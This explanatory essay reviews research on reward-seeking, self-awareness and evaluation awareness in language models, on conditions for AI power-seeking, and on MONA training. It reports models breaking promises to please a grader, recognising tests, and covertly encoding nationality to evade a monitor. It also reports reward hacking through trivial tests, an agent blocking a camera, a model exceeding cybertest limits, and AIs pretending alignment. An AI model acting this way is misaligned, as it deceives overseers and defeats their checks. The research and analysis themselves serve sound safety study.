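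Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They left the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

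They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

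The later version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still broke its promise. As training went on, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the parties disagreed about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between other parties.

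The experiment resembles the tests on rats that changed what an action caused. The researchers altered the model's beliefs about which action would earn approval and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would have produced the same behaviour after the change. The later version's behaviour depended strongly on the expected result, which is evidence of consequentialism. The finding also supports the fourth step of the package argument, because the model was aiming at something its developers did not intend.

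Seeking reward is different from cheating. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the study, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* of a model that could rig its code to pass the tests but doesn't because a grader might notice. It behaves as intended because it is seeking reward. Conversely, a simple game-playing program can find an unintended way to score points without any concept of a grader. But training a model to cheat seems to encourage reward-seeking. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

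Not every model trained in this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also caution that one model can seek reward in some settings and not in others. For example, it might think about graders when coding and just try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation.

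### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning and tests it across different training set-ups and models. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

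A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model succeeds 1,000 times during training, spread evenly across the kinds of task it is trained on, and each success strengthens the approach that produced it. In 990 of these successes, the model uses a habit that works only for that kind of task. In the other 10, it works out what the grader rewards, which helps with every kind. With 10 kinds of task, each habit gains from 99 successes and the general approach from 10. With 500 kinds, each habit gains from only about 2 successes, while the general approach still gains from 10.

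More generally, if the model uses the general approach in a share *p* of cases, that approach gains more than each habit when

*n* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For small *p*, the right-hand side is about 1/*p*, so an approach ten times rarer needs about ten times as many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* describes a similar trade-off, in which greater variety makes up for a strategy being rare at the start.

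The calculation also applies to planning, checking one's work or finding out what the user really wants, since these help with many tasks. A variety of tasks therefore doesn't by itself favour pleasing the grader over doing what developers intend. The grader's mistakes can favour pleasing it, because a model that exploits them scores higher than one that tries to do the job properly.

This is selection, as Ngo's claim requires, even if developers did not intend it. A company that varies its training to make a model more useful may also select for other traits.

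### Persistence and scale

Neither the results for o3 nor the argument about varied training shows that reinforcement learning increases scale. The argument concerns how widely a strategy applies, not how far ahead the model cares about the effects of its actions. A strategy can spread to thousands of kinds of task even if the model never considers anything beyond the end of each one.

The results for o3 don't clearly show greater persistence either. The later version broke a promise in order to finish a job only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model determined to finish would have broken the promise regardless of that belief. During training, the model's behavior came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

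A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, and might then care only about its score on the present task. Or it might seek approval to avoid retraining and pursue some other goal later, which would require a much larger scale. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition covers both. Researchers could test for the difference by offering a model a choice between a high score now and a lower score that would let it earn more on later tasks. If later versions accepted the lower score more often, and for rewards further in the future, that would be evidence of growing scale.

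## Self-awareness in language models

OpenAI's o3 applied facts about graders to its own situation when it kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. Ngo had suggested in *AGI safety from first principles* that an advanced language model might instead understand the world without representing itself in it, as a traveller can memorize a city map without knowing where they are on it.

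Ngo returned to the question with two colleagues in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They described "situational awareness" as the ability to work out which knowledge applies to oneself and use it to choose actions. Tests at the time were inconclusive, but in one curious early example, someone asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, and it made up code that called a language model much like itself.

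Researchers have since tested four abilities that come under self-awareness. For a chatbot that answers an airline's customers, they would be:

- knowing facts about itself, such as that it is a language model and can't see anyone's passport
- recognising its present situation, such as whether a message comes from a customer or a tester
- predicting its own behaviour, such as whether it would grant a refund if the customer kept insisting
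- reporting its internal states, such as whether it is representing the idea of a refund while it writes about luggage.

### Knowing facts about oneself

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test several of these abilities together. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as covering seven components of situational awareness.

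A model's ability to state correct facts about itself is weak evidence of self-awareness. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" just because it learned to in training.

It is harder for a model to know what it can and can't do than to know what it is for. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which models understood their purpose well but their limits much less well. It also cites work from 2022 in which larger models were better at judging their own answers. A model may make such judgements without checking what it knows. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism that judged whether a name was familiar seemed to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about it.

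### Recognising a test

Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone had a genuine need for the output. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than their predecessors.

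The models' ratings partly reflected writing style. All of the models rated real sessions as more natural when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared base models, which have mainly learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The best AUROC across 37 open models was 0.71, while people scored 0.82. Instruction training raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07. On that trend, instruction training raised the score as much as making a model between 5 and 270 times larger would.

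However, many of these models were mainly recognising the format of a test. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51. It recognised over 90% of the test prompts that looked like a benchmark, but it also classed nearly all the real prompts that looked like one as tests. It would probably have mistaken a student's multiple-choice homework question for a test of the model.

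The model's internal activity also contained information that its answers did not show. Rewording the questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset cut Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 34%, but a probe of its internal activity still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifting this activity towards "test" made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and shifting it towards "real use" made it comply less often, with changes of up to 7.5 percentage points.

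A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of one set of runs, while models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such rates may be unreliable, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview therefore covers unspoken awareness separately.

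### Predicting one's own behaviour

Laine and colleagues also asked models to predict their own answers. According to Lindsey, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did fairly well, but no model did much better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules it would follow.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the records lacked. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

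Much of the apparent self-knowledge in language models may be repetition of what their training text says about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed controls for this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, including how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates.

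| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

The last two rows also come from models that had seen the exact questions. If the models had been describing themselves, their predictions should have matched their own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour, but the correlations were 0.27 for their own and 0.25 for other models'. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general made the answers more flattering. When models had only a description, this wording lowered their predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

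These results support the sceptic. The newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small improvement. Models differed most on tests involving long tasks with tools, where they had to predict from the opening situation alone. Low correlations there may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast a long task.

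But text about AI systems in the training data can't explain everything models say about themselves. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, even though they hadn't been trained to describe themselves. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights. For example, it might learn to give a flat's rent three times as much weight as its size. The model could then report these weights, which it couldn't have learned from text about AI systems.

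*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a tiny adjustment to a model was enough for it to describe itself in this way, and that the model represented this self-knowledge differently in different domains. The model's self-knowledge therefore looks more like separate pieces of knowledge than a general picture of itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge directly, using records of each model's behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves improved in the areas the training covered, but the training also changed their behaviour. A model might learn to report that it gives in to 30% of objections when, after training, it gives in to only 20%.

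### Reporting internal states

Lindsey tested introspection by planting concepts in a model's internal activity. To find the pattern for "bread", for instance, Lindsey recorded the activity when the model was asked about bread and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one while the pattern was active. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name it correctly. The report had to come before the model wrote the word, because otherwise it could get the answer from its own output.

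At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected word about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The model could not have learned from its training text which word the researcher would choose, so it was not just repeating what it had read. The injections also did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making the model say yes.

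Noticing that a concept has been injected and naming that concept seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Both models often noticed that something had happened but named the wrong concept, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, Qwen said yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so the form of the question explains only part of the effect.

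Even when a model notices an injected thought, it may be detecting only that something is odd, not that its own activity has changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't alter its activity. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When given a separate option for manipulation through text, the models still couldn't tell it apart from an injected thought.

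*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises a more general objection. If changing an internal pattern changes what a model reports, the report depends on that pattern, but the pattern need not be the state the report describes. This objection applies most strongly to the details of a report. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", and Lindsey accepts that the model may have made this up.

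### The effect of training on these reports

Base models did badly at Lindsey's task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms nearly disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training data on many different subjects had this effect, and no single subject was essential.

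Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction responsible for refusals from the trained Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model may have learned to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by giving a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. What a model has read about AI can therefore raise or lower the accuracy of its reports.

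Base models can do better on a different task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence was affected. The base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later.

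This does not imply that the model has broad access to its own workings. A simple probe could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The alteration leaves an easily found trace, and the model may have learned to detect that trace without being able to report anything else about itself.

### One trait or several

Even recognising tests does not behave like a single ability. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of it across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. In that one, models that were better at recognising tests were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed. The correlation was strong enough (−0.79) that it is unlikely to be due to luck, even though one in 15 might pass the usual threshold by chance.

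It is less clear how the four abilities correlate with each other, because these studies used different models. The abilities do differ in how they relate to general capability and to training.

| Ability | More capable models | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about oneself | Larger models judge their own answers better | Can supply the facts directly |
| Recognising a test | Newer models do better; size alone has a small effect | Instruction training helps, though format explains much of the success |
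| Predicting one's own behaviour | No detectable improvement | Helps in the areas trained on, but changes the behaviour |
| Reporting internal states | Mixed | Preference training makes yes-or-no reports more reliable; base models can already locate a change |

The entry for internal states is mixed because Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests, but capability poorly predicted how the other Claude models ranked. In smaller open models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the ability appeared at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally increased with size.

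At least some of these abilities don't seem to require goals. OLMo's base model had not been trained to carry out tasks for anyone, yet it could identify which sentence the researchers had altered. It is also the closest of these systems to the model Ngo imagined. It had some access to itself after learning from text, but other base models could not reliably detect whether anything had happened to them.

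Self-awareness of this kind can also be high while planning and scale are low. OLMo answered with a single digit, without considering any sequence of actions or later effect. AlphaGo Zero is the reverse case, since it searches through many continuations but shows no sign of representing itself.

But Ngo's definition also requires a system to understand that its behaviour affects the world, and most of these tests leave that out. A model could name its developer, recognise that it is being tested and report an injected word without considering the effects of its answer. The o3 experiment comes closer to testing this understanding, because the model's choice depended on how it expected a grader to respond. This part of self-awareness is harder to separate from consequentialism.

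## Which traits make an agent dangerous

A system can understand its own situation and foresee the effects of its actions without being dangerous. Researchers who worry that AI might seize power think a system would need several traits at once to do so, along with a suitable goal and the means to act on it. If all of these conditions are necessary, removing one might make a system safe.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

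In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks or keeps power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Power here includes resources, freedom, survival and protection from modification. The usual reason to expect such behaviour is that power helps with almost any goal, but Carlsmith sets out six conditions and says this gives an AI a reason to act only if it meets them.

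| Carlsmith's condition | What it requires | Nearest of Ngo's traits |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The AI can search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out | Planning |
| Planning-driven behaviour | Planning actually determines what the AI does in the case at hand | None |
| Adequate execution coherence | The AI does not abandon or undermine its plan before finishing it | Coherence |
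| Consideration of rogue options | The AI's search includes a plan for going rogue, so it has to understand how it could gain power and why that would help | Planning and self-awareness |
| Consequentialism | Some part of the AI's motivation concerns outcomes in the world | Consequentialism |
| Adequate time horizon | The AI cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it | Scale |

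Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects. His coherence condition requires only that the AI be coherent enough to finish one plan. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent over many actions, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the plan is short or easy.

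Carlsmith's condition for consequentialism is weaker than Ngo's, which requires an agent to choose mainly by outcomes. Carlsmith requires only that the AI care a little about some outcome, so an AI that follows rules in nearly everything but slightly prefers a world with more trees would qualify.

The time horizon in the table is how far into the future an AI cares about outcomes, which is separate from the length of task it can complete. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes might benefit from hacking into extra computers but not have time to do so. The faster an AI can gain and use power, the shorter the time horizon over which doing so would help it, so the same goal could be harmless in a slow system and dangerous in a fast one.

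An AI that hasn't considered going rogue might be like a loyal employee who has never thought of embezzling money and would reject the idea at once. Or it might be like someone without a conscience who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour but would gladly do it. Carlsmith worries more about relying on the second kind of AI not to think of going rogue, because people would then be safe only as long as a very intelligent system kept missing an opportunity.

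In Carlsmith's view, existing AI agents already meet four of the conditions at least weakly: agentic planning, planning-driven behaviour, coherence and consequentialism. Companies want these traits in systems that run scientific experiments or week-long coding projects. He finds the other two conditions harder to judge. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. But some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require looking ahead. A long time horizon could also arise by accident, for instance if developers trained a model to be harmless and it came to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

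### When going rogue is worthwhile

An agent that meets all six conditions may still have no good reason to go rogue. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live that way (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion), and how happy she is with her current job (satisfaction).

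Carlsmith does not assume that an AI calculates expected values exactly, but a rough formula shows how these fit together. If *p* is the chance of success, she steals when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

Suppose her ambition is 100, her inhibition 30, her failure aversion 80 and her satisfaction 10. With an even chance of success, the left side is −5, so she stays honest. She would steal only if *p* were above 0.6. If weaker security at the company raised *p* to 0.95, the left side would be 62.5 and she would steal, even though her traits had not changed.

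We can't tell from an agent's traits alone whether it is dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. But if a superintelligent AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a way that its inhibitions allowed. Even slight ambition might then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith considers it much less clear that an AI without such an advantage would go rogue.

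### Intelligence, means of acting and goals

A shorter list comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They hold that an AI must have three things to pose a serious risk of escaping human control:

- intelligence, which is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it
- affordances, which are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances, because of complete paralysis.
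- goal-directedness, by which they mean only that the system prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program has this because it prefers winning to losing.

Affordances resemble efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, and Carlsmith would count them among an AI's options. The list has no separate conditions for coherence or for how far ahead a goal extends.

Bengio and colleagues argue that taking away any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose to build a system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part of it, the world model, would produce theories that explain the available data. Another, the inference machine, would estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question by averaging over those theories. Suppose one theory about a new drug has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 2% chance of serious harm, while a rival theory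 has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 50% chance. The system should answer

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.164.

Each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. Some predictions, such as election forecasts, influence what they predict. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system's forecast has no effect. A real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, which leaves some room for unintended influence. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

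Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, act on the answers and report the results to it. The whole system would then have a goal even though the model inside it had none, as with the trading program that queries an oracle. As a safeguard, another copy of Scientist AI could estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm and withhold the risky ones. This would not stop someone who removed the safeguard, and they say that laws and international treaties are needed too.

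### Why the correlation between conditions matters

Suppose a future AI must meet three conditions to be dangerous, and each has a probability of 0.5. The chance that it meets all three depends on how the conditions are related.

| Relation between the conditions | Chance of meeting all three |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Each one raises the chance of the next to 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
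| Always together | 0.5 |

A longer list makes the difference larger. With six conditions, the chance is about 0.016 if they are independent but still 0.5 if they always occur together. Dividing a danger into many conditions and multiplying their probabilities can therefore make it look remote, unless each probability is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. If Soares is right that the ability to finish long tasks comes with wanting things, the figure for highly capable agents is nearer the bottom of the table.

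Independence is also less reassuring when there are many AIs. If companies build ten AIs, each with an independent 0.125 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%.

Removing one trait reduces risk even if the traits are not independent, as long as the trait does not return. If the three traits always occur together and engineers permanently remove one, the risk falls from 0.5 to 0, a bigger reduction than the fall from 0.125 to 0 in the independent case. But if the other two traits always bring the missing one back, the risk returns to 0.5. Partial restoration can also undo most of the benefit. In the independent case, if the trait comes back in 40% of the systems that have the other two, the risk is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, only slightly below the original 0.125.

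We can't tell from a correlation between two traits whether they can be separated. The same training may produce both, in which case different training might separate them. Or one trait may help to produce the other. For example, an agent that plans well but forgets its goals between tasks might learn to leave itself notes.

### An attempt to limit foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) tried to limit how far ahead training encourages an agent to look. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because the early steps can make later evaluations unreliable, and people may not understand the strategy as a whole.

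Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the future rewards and adds an overseer's approval, *a*:

r₁ + *a*₁.

The overseer bases this approval on how useful the action seems likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can therefore learn to take actions with distant benefits, but only when the overseer expects those benefits.

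Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn an immediate reward of 1.0, but they are hard to pass, so the program earns only 0.5. Simplistic tests earn 0.9 immediately, and the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the two rewards, so it favours the simplistic tests, by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA counts only the immediate reward for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones, by 1.0 to 0.9.

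Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from whether training credited the first step with the second step's reward.

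In another experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its rewritten applications. Given the same finances, it wrote more critically about an English applicant than a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. After training with MONA, the same change had little effect, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

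In a third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could score with both, but an agent trained with MONA did not. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of look-ahead distances.

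### The price and limits of MONA

By design, MONA agents usually earn less reward than agents that optimise for the whole task. They also miss good strategies that people don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

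The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each task, and the copy's result served as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decision. Looking at results can therefore remove the protection, though an overseer who wants more accurate approval will be tempted to do it.

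MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could write code that returned the expected answer to each test. Designers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate, and this gets harder as a system becomes able to do more damage in a single step.

It is also unclear how much of a trait MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence its later rewards. But the proof only covers what training encourages, and an agent could still plan ahead for other reasons. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. If a model had picked up a goal elsewhere in its training, MONA would not necessarily remove it. An overseer who approves of far-sighted actions might even encourage long-term goals, as Ngo later worried about training highly competent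 agents. We can't tell from the experiments, because the language tasks had only two steps and the longer task used a very simple agent.

### Harm by other routes

An agent that lacks one of Carlsmith's conditions can still do harm, because his list covers only the danger of agents seeking power. An agent in charge of a chemical plant might open the wrong valve because it lost track of its instructions, and this could kill people without any plan to seize power. The more an agent can affect, the more damage such incoherent failures can do.

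An AI can also gain power without seeking it. Ngo gives the example of a system that trades shares very well without understanding how this affects society. If it kept making money, its owners might let it manage more and more of the economy. Removing its goals would not prevent this, because the people who relied on it would give it the power.

An AI might instead value power for its own sake. Carlsmith suggests this could happen if gaining power often helped the AI earn rewards during training. Such an AI would not need large-scale goals or elaborate plans, just as humanity, in Ngo's example, came to control the world without a common plan. Carlsmith treats this as a separate argument that requires specific evidence about what AIs learn to want, since it no longer relies on power being generally useful.

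A narrow goal can be enough to cause less extreme harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. The task required no concern for the distant future, so a low score for scale would not have been a reason to expect safe behaviour.

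A highly goal-directed AI whose main goal was to remain under human control might score high on all six of Ngo's traits and never seek power. It would use its planning and flexibility to stay under control when circumstances changed. Confirming that it had this goal would be difficult, because an AI that only pretended to have it could behave the same way until it had a good opportunity to seek power.

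### What present reassurance rests on

AI companies now publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 2026, makes several claims about different conditions for danger. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop many possible harms. If each claim were well supported, a mistake about one would not be disastrous.

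The first of these claims rests on limited capability, and Anthropic lists several ways its argument could fail. The models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Undetected test recognition would weaken the evidence about both abilities and goals, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the argument, but it is fairly brief and uses only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but made no redactions.

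Limited capability provides less reassurance as models improve. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 0.2 chance that a model with those capabilities would have harmful goals and get past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.01. If a later model has a 0.9 chance of being capable enough and the second probability stays at 0.2, the risk rises to 0.18.

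The change may also be hard to notice in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning about AI doing AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities relevant to such research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

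Evidence about goals would have to provide some of the assurance of safety that limited capability provides now. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or just taught it to do well on the tests.
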